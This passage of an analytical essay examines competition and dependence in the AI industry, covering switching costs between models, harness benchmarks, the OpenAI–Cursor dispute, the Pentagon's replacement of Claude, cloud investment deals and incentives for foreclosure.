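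The choice of large base models is narrow because few developers release them. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American open release had fewer than 130 billion weights, while Chinese developers released models of up to 2.78 trillion. ITWeb's *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* reports that Peter DeSantis of Amazon said customers moving to open weights had to rely on a few companies, mostly in China, and worried about continuity of supply, security and new regulations. DeSantis was introducing Amazon's alternative, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights. Its licence lets companies fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, according to ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026).

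### Starting again with each new base

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which was already out of date when Composer 2.5 came out. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) notes that Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, four weeks earlier. K3 followed in July and K3.1 Pro in November, and Cursor was still selling Composer 2.5 in December.

Cursor couldn't simply move its improvements to the new models, because fine-tuning produces changes to particular weights. Suppose one weight was 3 in the old model and fine-tuning raised it by 2, to 5. If the developer's next version has already moved that weight to 4.5, adding 2 gives 6.5, which may be worse than leaving it at 4.5. Adding the old changes may still work between very similar versions, but a model with a new architecture may have no corresponding weight to change. K2.5, for example, uses 8 of 384 experts in a layer for each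 token, while K3 uses 16 of 896.

A company that switches to another model can keep its data, practice tasks, tests and training software, which may be the most valuable part of the work. But it has to pay for the training again, and some of what its staff have learned won't apply. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which a company gets better at adapting one family of AI models as it uses it, and loses some of that advantage if it switches to another. A developer may therefore charge a low price at first, so that customers build up experience that makes them reluctant to leave. This works less well if the experience carries over to other models, but the paper doesn't measure how much carries over in practice.

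A company can also keep using its old base model indefinitely, but competitors may start from a better one, and the developer might not release another. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then kept Muse Spark's weights private in April 2026. Companies that had built on Llama could keep using it but couldn't download and adapt its replacement.

A company can end this dependence by training a model from scratch, if it can get enough chips. In April 2026 Cursor said that a lack of computing capacity was limiting its models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). It then began training a much larger model with SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 data centre has the computing capacity of a million Nvidia H100 chips. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the new model was not built on an open-weight model and used ten to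 twenty times as much computing as Cursor's earlier ones.

This was probably Grok 4.5, which SpaceX released in July and said it had trained with Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reports that the training used tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Cursor got a model that didn't depend on Moonshot's next release, but only by using the computing power of SpaceX, which was buying Cursor. Most companies that adapt open models have no such partner and will have to wait for the next base model, then adapt that one too.

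## Replacing the model beneath an application

Unlike Cursor, most companies that build applications haven't trained their own model. They send requests to someone else's model, and in principle they can send the next request to a different one. The easier it is to switch, the less the model's developer can raise prices or dictate terms.

### Changing a name in the code

A request to a hosted model includes the model's name, so the simplest replacement changes only that name. Moving to another developer usually means also changing the address the request is sent to, but many hosts imitate OpenAI's interface, so the rest of the code can often stay the same. With a routing service such as OpenRouter, the application sends every request to one address, and the service passes it to the model the customer has chosen. Programmers can also keep their tools when they change models. The Model Context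 Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets them connect a tool such as a database search once and use it in any harness that supports the protocol.

Even satisfied customers have to make such changes, because developers retire old models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most code needs only a new model name, but two of the suggested replacements lack GPT-5's "minimal" reasoning setting, and one of those two can use tools only through OpenAI's newer interface. For users of GPT-5 mini, the suggested replacement raises the price per million tokens from $0.25 to $1 for input and from $2 to $5 for output.

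Google, by contrast, automatically sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Requests still work, but the answers, speed and cost change whether or not the customer has tested the new model.

The version of GPT-5 being retired dates from August 2025, so an application built on it at launch got 16 months of use. Frequent retirements like this make it easier for a developer's customers to switch to a rival. If a company has to adjust and retest its application for the developer's next model anyway, switching adds only whatever extra work the rival's model needs.

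### What companies fit to one model

Prompts need rewriting more often than anything else. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes moving an application called Tursio from older OpenAI models to newer ones. Its engineers found that the move took significant effort, even with a set of representative tests. The newer models needed more explicit instructions, and some prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

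Experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts for individual models on chess puzzles and gave them unchanged to other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 improved, 16 got worse and two stayed the same. The prompt that helped its own model most made five others worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tested whether one sentence follows from another, borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, though the models gave the same answer as before on about 90% of questions. A borrowed prompt therefore usually does little damage, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will do more. An agent's prompt also has to govern hundreds of tool calls, so it has more chances to fail than a prompt for a puzzle.

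An application's memory of its users is easy to move if it consists of written notes, since any model can read them. Some systems instead learn a list of numbers for each user that a different model cannot interpret. *Don't Start Over* (2026) presents a way to convert these lists and tests it by moving them through a chain of five models. Performance dipped slightly after a move to a weaker model, but the method avoided relearning every user's preferences.

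A customer that switches to a new model has to redo its fine-tuning. If it used the developer's fine-tuning service, it also can't keep running the old version once the developer retires the base model. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 stop working on the same day as GPT-5 itself.

A company also needs its own tests to judge whether a replacement is good enough. Companies that kept their tests on OpenAI's platform had a second migration to manage, because OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard and a tool for building agents for retirement on 30 November 2026. In regulated or secret work, someone else then has to approve the new model, which can take longer than all the engineering.

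### Harness and model, measured separately

A harness would be a serious obstacle to switching if it worked well only with the model its makers had in mind. The most careful test of this is by Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command shell. They also repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, to see how far scores move by chance. Four of the models attempted a large set of software repairs, and these are the percentages they completed on the first run:

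| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2 | 79.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7 | 71.5 | 66.6 |

Changing the model while keeping Claude Code as the harness moves the score by up to 25 points, whereas changing the harness while keeping the model moves it by at most 9 points, and usually by much less. On a separate set of 45 hard tasks, the median harness change altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

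Some pairings of harness and model were exceptions. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that the output limit had cut off, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Claude Code had an advantage of about 2 points with Anthropic's own model, but it worked about as well as the other harnesses with models from Anthropic's competitors. So a developer's harness doesn't seem to tie its users to that developer's models.

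*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested Kimi K3 and two other open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%.

*Position* (2026), a paper criticising coding benchmarks, points to much larger harness effects, with gaps of 20 points or more between harnesses that all ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Liu and Han advise caution with such figures because most come from single runs, and repeated runs of one unchanged system can differ by up to 6 points. They add that some harnesses may be better connected to the benchmark than others. In one study they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. This is a concern for anyone replacing a model, since a careless connection can lower scores by far more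 than the choice of harness changes them.

Harness design matters more when the model's context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context and compared two versions of a harness. The improved version shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent completed 72 of 169 tasks with the improved version, up from 43. OpenAI's current models accept about a million tokens, so this result probably applies more to people who run models on limited hardware.

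The choice of harness affects cost more consistently than it affects success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold between harnesses, while success rates differed by no more than 8 points. They also cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, scored 57.8% using 3.9 million input tokens in one harness and 52.1% using 256.9 million in another. Token counts exaggerate the difference in the bill because cached input is heavily discounted. Liu and Han applied list prices, including the discount, and found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. A company that changes models should therefore recheck its costs, even if the answers are just as good.

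Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained inside a particular harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Cursor's Composer may have the same weakness, but outsiders can't easily try it in another harness.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The researchers in the experiments above had time to prepare. OpenAI's dispute with Cursor looked likely to show what happens when a large application loses a supplier against its will, but the cut-off never took place.

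On 28 August 2026, about two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract allowed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, partly because Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had distilled OpenAI's models.

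On 12 November OpenAI extended access for Cursor, now called Grok Build, without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that it covers the whole GPT-6 family and adds protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs.

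Cursor's customers therefore lost access to OpenAI's newest models for about three months. A complete cut-off would have been worse for them, but perhaps not much worse. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude on Cursor within hours of OpenAI's notice. Customers could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) points out that several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies.

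Cursor was unusually well prepared to replace OpenAI's models, since it already offered several other companies' models and had one of its own. SpaceX still agreed to new restrictions to keep OpenAI as a supplier, though its models handled only 5% of the traffic. Either some customers valued those models more than you would expect from that share, or SpaceX thought offering every leading model was valuable in itself. Neither company has explained why it settled.

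### The Defense Department and Claude

The US Defense Department replaced a model that was already built into an application. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and it had become part of Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products.

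People who knew the systems expected the change to take longer. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, quotes a contractor's estimate that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff deliberately delayed the change because they still needed Claude or expected the dispute to end.

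Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had finished moving months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products on 5 October, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks late. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* notes that an appeals court had upheld the exclusion ten days earlier, which may have ended any hope of a reprieve.

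Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites several people who said the military was still using Claude in late September, including through Maven. If they were right, Michael's date for Maven was too early. He may have meant that Palantir had finished its part of the work, while some users still had access to Claude.

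It is equally hard to establish what the department lost. In March, one official said that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. Developers were about to lose the agents they had built to sift through data, and many had relied on Claude Code. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, was saying the replacement had had no operational impact. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Both men had reason to present the change as a success, and the people who complained in March mostly hadn't wanted it. Nobody has published a measurement of the same work before and after the replacement.

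Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's general-purpose AI platform, which had no API, couldn't run custom agents and had no access to email. A better model wouldn't have fixed those problems, so the difference doesn't show how much was lost by switching models.

Another large, secretive organisation whose leaders insist on replacing a model would probably also need about seven months. An ordinary company could take more or less time, because it doesn't need military certification but can't order its suppliers to hurry. The department now uses models from several developers, partly because Michael thinks relying on one was a mistake. The next replacement should be quicker, since the alternatives are already approved and in use.

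### Will models become a commodity?

If replacing a model is this feasible, developers may struggle to charge much more than it costs to run one. Narayanan and Kapur make a broader argument in *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, starting from the claim that leading models are largely interchangeable, that customers can switch cheaply and that developers can change their prices at will. Economic theory predicts that two companies selling the same thing will keep undercutting each other, because each can take all the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. For a model, that is the cost of inference, which leaves nothing to pay for training.

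Narayanan and Kapur find support in the history of railways, electricity, telecoms and other industries that needed enormous investment. In the late 1990s, for example, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices collapsed and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Enterprise software companies, by contrast, have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades, largely because their customers find it hard to leave. They conclude that AI developers will move into applications and build switching costs of their own, and that customers and regulators should worry about this before it happens.

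A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. The most a developer can charge before a customer leaves for a rival is roughly

$$p = c + v + s$$

per million tokens, where *c* is the lowest price the rival can afford to charge, *v* is what the customer would pay extra for the better model, and *s* is the cost of switching divided by the millions of tokens the customer expects to buy. Narayanan and Kapur think *v* and *s* are small today, and that developers will try to raise *s*.

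**Are the models interchangeable?** *Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, argues that cheap open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for a frontier model. But in the essay's own example, MiniMax M2.5 costs $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $25. Few customers would pay 22 times as much if the cheaper model were nearly as good for their work, so any such limit is very high. The leading closed models are closer to each other. In the comparison with Composer, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were nearly level on every test but one, though that exception means a customer with a particular task may still have a clear favourite.

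For a simple application, switching models is roughly the configuration change that Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe. Their claim that a fine-tuned model always stays with the customer is wrong for models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, and switching takes two engineers three months. At $200,000 a year each, that costs $100,000, so over one year the current developer could charge about 10% more than an equally good rival. That matters, but it's far smaller than the premium enterprise software companies can charge. The Defense Department's switching cost was much higher. Switching costs less for companies like Cursor that already use several models, because they have done most of the work in advance.

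List prices don't show whether prices are falling towards cost. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-5 for output and 60% more for input, but it is a much better model, and outsiders don't know what it costs to run. Kimi K3 is a cleaner test because several companies sold access to the same weights. None of the first outside hosts undercut Moonshot, although its price was probably well above the hardware cost of a busy service. A chip shortage may explain this. Cutting prices makes sense only if a company can serve the customers it wins, and most hosts had little spare capacity. Narayanan and Kapur expect supply to catch up eventually, as it did with railways, so high prices in 2026 don't refute their view.

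Anthropic's accounts also suggest that prices are still above the cost of inference. In May, the company told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, about $559 million. That is only 5% of revenue, but operating profit is normally calculated after subtracting the costs of research and training as well as inference. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that Anthropic expected to return to losses later in the year and that its accounting methods were unclear.

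The model layer might still keep its profits, mainly because the best model keeps getting better. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* considered a future in which greater training capacity gives a few developers a lasting lead in quality. Without the plateau that the paper expected, this possibility deserves more weight than the paper gave it. Developers might also learn from how customers use their models, as Google did with search. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that this will work widely, since business contracts usually forbid training on customers' data, but they think coding may be an exception.

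Their stronger objection is that a developer has to pay for its lead again with every model. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4 times per year since 2016. A developer can therefore earn a good margin on its current model and still have nothing left after training the next one. This makes *v* real but expensive to maintain, which gives developers a reason to work on *s* as well.

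A model developer that moves into applications won't hold customers with a harness alone, judging by how well Claude Code runs other companies' models. The Defense Department found it hardest to give up the agents and workflows that staff and contractors had built with Claude, and these would be worth far more to a developer than its application's code. But other companies can benefit from them too. Sankar said that the freedom to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older military systems. During the seven months it took to replace Claude, the department became more dependent on the application above it.

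## Ownership, contracts and the incentive to favour one's own products

Palantir could put other models into Maven partly because no model developer owns Palantir. Many AI companies are less independent. Some are vertically integrated, meaning they own or control two or more layers, and others are linked by investments and long contracts. These ties affect who gets scarce chips and good service, and whether a supplier gains by treating a competitor badly.

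### Investment in return for cloud spending

Cloud companies have financed leading AI developers partly with money that comes back to them. In a typical deal, the cloud company buys shares in the developer, or lends it money that can later turn into shares, and the developer promises to spend at least a certain amount on the cloud company's services. The developer then trains and runs its models on those services and pays for them out of the investment and its own revenue.

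Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $4 billion of it on the company's cloud services. If those services cost the cloud company 60 cents per dollar of sales, it pays $3.4 billion for $5 billion of shares. That consists of the $1 billion that doesn't come back and $2.4 billion for chips, power and staff. The saving depends on having spare capacity. If other customers would have paid full price for the same chips, the shares effectively cost the full $5 billion.

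The best evidence on these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission. The staff used legal powers to get internal documents about three partnerships. By January 2025, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google.

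At least one cloud company had publicly claimed that its investment and its cloud contract were separate. But one company's internal list of reasons for its partnership began with the developer's cloud spending. One company also noted that if the developer ran out of money, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it.

The investors got more than shares and sales. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own API before putting it on the investor's cloud. At least one investor saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, which a supplier that also competes with its customer could use to decide which products to copy. One investor planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive.

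The FTC staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the published version of their report mostly hides which company did what. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) and became the agency's chairman days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

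Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when the staff collected their documents. In October 2025 the two companies announced looser terms. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts but kept a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the next month.

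### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's current terms are in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum amounts from an amended version, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the dates and investments.

| Supplier | Anthropic's minimum spending | Until | Investment agreed in 2026 |
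|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $10.0 billion, and up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $5.0 billion, and up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | – |

Microsoft also owns shares in Anthropic. Anthropic owes the minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, although Sean points out that it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. Anthropic can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

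The investments also depend on the commercial relationship. Amazon will invest a further $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google can defer part of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon may own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google 14.99%, though either investor can waive its own limit. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans that it couldn't convert into shares because of its limit. Zinner explains that when these loans fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts.

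At the time of the FTC's study, AI developers were promising to spend a large part of the money they had received from cloud companies with those same companies. Anthropic now owes Amazon and Google $231 billion, more than four times the $50 billion that the two agreed to invest or make available in 2026. Most of that $231 billion will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, rather than from Amazon and Google.

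Anthropic is therefore taking a large risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice its annual revenue at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

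Anthropic acknowledges in a filing that companies that supply, invest in and compete with it may have different interests from its own, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes its response, a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside companies will provide the buildings and power and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. Broadcom, Anthropic's largest partner in the plan, also helps Google design its TPU chips. If the leased machines are mostly TPUs, as seems likely, Anthropic will depend less on Google's data centres but still need its chip designs.

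### SpaceX, Cursor and Hugging Face

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is easier to leave. The first agreement, signed on 6 May 2026, gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The site had over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the reported rent was $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

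By October, further agreements had raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Zinner reports that rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave if it finds cheaper chips, and SpaceX could take its chips back to run Grok. In a shortage, Anthropic probably couldn't replace hundreds of thousands of GPUs in three months.

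Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* treats the lease as proof that SpaceX can sell computing independently of its own model. That seems right. The lease is good evidence that a company can own two layers and still supply a competitor in one of them, but weaker evidence that the competitor can rely on the arrangement.

SpaceX also owns a major application, Cursor, whose maker it finished buying on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). OpenAI planned to stop supplying Cursor because it didn't trust the new owner, but later dropped the plan. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of control.

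OpenAI had a commercial motive as well. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that the withdrawal would have strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI may have acted for both reasons, since the new restrictions in the final agreement suggest that the worry about misuse was not just an excuse.

Anthropic also sells a coding agent, but it offered Cursor more capacity. Anthropic rented computing infrastructure from SpaceX, so it had more to lose from a dispute.

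In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the main website for open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain open to everyone. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) also quotes Jensen Huang's promise that developers won't have to use Nvidia's chips. It reports the objection that Nvidia could still make models from the site run fastest on its own hardware.

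The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. The inquiry may not lead to any action. Nvidia would achieve little by removing rivals' models from the site, because developers can publish the files elsewhere. Slower support for AMD's chips would be harder to notice and might do more harm, since hosts want to run a new model on the day it comes out.

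### Two markups or one

Common ownership can also lower prices. If a developer and an application company each add a markup, users pay more than they would if one company owned both, and the two companies earn less in total. Economists call this double marginalization.

Suppose a task costs a developer $2 to run. An application company could sell 10 million tasks a year if it charged nothing, and loses a million sales for every dollar it adds to the price. The developer earns the most by charging the application company $6 per task. The application company then earns the most by charging users $8, and sells 2 million tasks. The developer makes $8 million and the application company $4 million. A single company that did both would charge $6, sell 4 million tasks and make $16 million, so its owners and users would both be better off.

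The companies can get this result without merging. The application could pay the developer $2 per task plus a fixed sum of, say, $10 million a year. The application would then charge $6, and each company would earn $2 million more. Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud suppliers have a similar effect. Anthropic owes Amazon $110 billion however much capacity it uses, so using more costs it nothing extra until its usage reaches that amount.

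### When a supplier gains from worse service

The main argument against common ownership is the risk of foreclosure, which means using control of an input to deny rivals access to it or make their access worse. If a developer sells both API access and its own application, it can win some users from rival applications by giving those rivals slower or less reliable service. But some rivals will then close or move to another developer, and the first developer will lose the fees they paid for access.

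Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, turns this into a mathematical model. One developer supplies several identical rivals and chooses the quality of service, between 0 and 1, that each application gets. It gives its own application better service than the rivals if

$$\alpha\, m\, s_U\left[(1-s_U)+s\right] > \frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}$$

The symbols mean:

- *α*: the share of an application's quality that comes from the model service, rather than from the application company's own work
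- *m*: the developer's profit margin on each sale of its own application
- *s_U*: the market share of the developer's application
- *s*: the market share of each rival
- *p*: what a rival pays for access to the model
- *ρ*: the probability that a rival enters the market with this developer's model
- *η*: the percentage by which *ρ* rises when the rivals' service improves by 1%
- *q*: the quality of service the rivals get

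The left side is what the developer's application gains from getting better service and from a rival getting worse service. The right side is the API revenue the developer loses by making the rival's service worse.

Suppose *α* = 0.6, *m* = 1, *s_U* = 0.4, *s* = 0.1, *p* = 0.2, *ρ* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.5. The left side is 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168. If *η* = 0.5, the right side is 0.1, so the developer favours its own application. If *η* = 1, the right side is 0.2 and the incentive disappears. The developer therefore has less incentive to favour its own application when rivals can easily leave.

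This calculation holds *q* fixed to keep the illustration simple. In the full model the developer chooses *q*, and the difference between its own application's service and the rivals' is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left\{\alpha\, m\, s_U\left[(1-s_U)+s\right]-\frac{p\,\rho\,\eta}{q}\right\}$$

where *γ* measures how quickly the cost of better service rises. With *η* = 0.5, the developer would choose *q* = 0.5 if *γ* were 0.152, and would give its own application about 0.95. If *η* then rose to 1 and nothing else changed, the developer would raise the rivals' service to about 0.74. The difference would fall from 0.45 to 0.21, and would disappear only when *η* reached about 1.6. So in the full model, customers have to be more mobile than the simple calculation suggests.

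Most of the difference in this example comes from making the developer's own application better, which accounts for 0.144 of the 0.168 on the left side. Only 0.024 comes from taking users away from a weakened rival, so someone who measured a gap between the two services couldn't assume that the developer had made the rivals' service worse on purpose.

### How far the model applies

Besanson's model has only one supplier, but real application companies can choose between several. Besanson uses *η* to cover everything a badly treated rival might do, whether it closes, moves to another developer or sends part of its traffic elsewhere. Switching AI models is easy for many applications, so their *η* is probably high. Besanson also considers a developer that treats rivals well until they have built their products around its AI model, then lets the service get worse, but not quite enough to make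 switching worthwhile.

The profit on API sales gives developers a strong reason not to drive customers away. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. But Anthropic reports that demand exceeds its computing capacity. If another customer is waiting for the same chips, a developer loses very little by cutting off a rival that buys its API. A shortage can therefore make foreclosure more attractive, an effect that the formula leaves out.

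Besanson also estimates the service gap at 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, but these figures deserve little weight. Several of the inputs, including *η*, are Besanson's own judgments, and the published inputs don't produce the published results. With Google's values and 20 equal rivals, the formula gives at most 0.09, whatever market share Google's application has and even if worse service cost Google no API revenue.

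There is little direct evidence of foreclosure. Claude Code competes with other coding tools that use Anthropic's API, but in April 2026 Besanson knew of no public evidence that Claude Code got better service. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse before Opus 4.7 came out, and some suspected Anthropic of moving chips to other projects. Anthropic denied having done so deliberately. A shortage or a change in what customers were asking for could look the same from outside. A fair test would be to send identical requests through an AI company's own application and its API at the same times, over several months.

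Microsoft is a counterexample. It owns Windows, Office and a large stake in OpenAI, so it could easily steer people towards OpenAI's models, but since March 2026 it has let Microsoft 365 Copilot customers choose Claude. Besanson attributes this to competition and pressure from regulators, though Microsoft may also have seen that customers wanted Claude.

Cloud companies face the same choice when they supply developers. Amazon sells Anthropic computing capacity and also develops its own Nova models. A 12% stake wouldn't do much to discourage Amazon from favouring Nova, because it would lose at most 12 cents for every dollar of profit that Anthropic lost. The minimum payments further weaken Anthropic's position, since it owes them even if it would rather use another supplier. Anthropic has some protection, because it could end the contract over a serious breach and can take any business above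 the minimum elsewhere. It also runs Claude on four families of chips, which makes moving easier.

Developers without such contracts may have a harder time getting GPUs. In 2023, one of the cloud companies in the FTC's study wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods and couldn't commit to long deals. In a shortage, long contracts with a few large developers leave fewer GPUs for everyone else, even if the cloud company isn't trying to harm anyone.

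### Access to the strongest models

A developer can also withhold its best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available but limited the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to about 12 partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave security as the reason. Mythos was far better at hacking than the company's earlier models, and the partners were to use it to secure their software.

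Besanson describes such a restriction with two numbers. The first is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the generally available one, which Besanson puts at 25–40% for Mythos in cybersecurity. The second is the share of paying customers that the developer leaves out. Anthropic left out almost all of its more than 300,000 business customers. A developer's potential gain from foreclosure rises with both numbers.

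Besanson argues that this advantage lasts as long as the developer withholds the model, whereas competition tends to reduce an advantage in speed or reliability. This claim seems too strong, because another developer can release an equally capable model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind in cyber capabilities.

Either security concerns or a commercial motive could have led Anthropic to restrict the model, so the restriction alone doesn't show which mattered more. But the partners included Google and Microsoft, which Anthropic would probably have left out if it mainly wanted to hold back competitors. It also promised a wider release once it had suitable safeguards, and in June it released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, to all customers.

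None of this helped a small security company that had to compete with Anthropic's partners in the meantime. Besanson accepts that a restricted release can still be better for society if the model could do serious harm to outsiders.

### When common ownership helps

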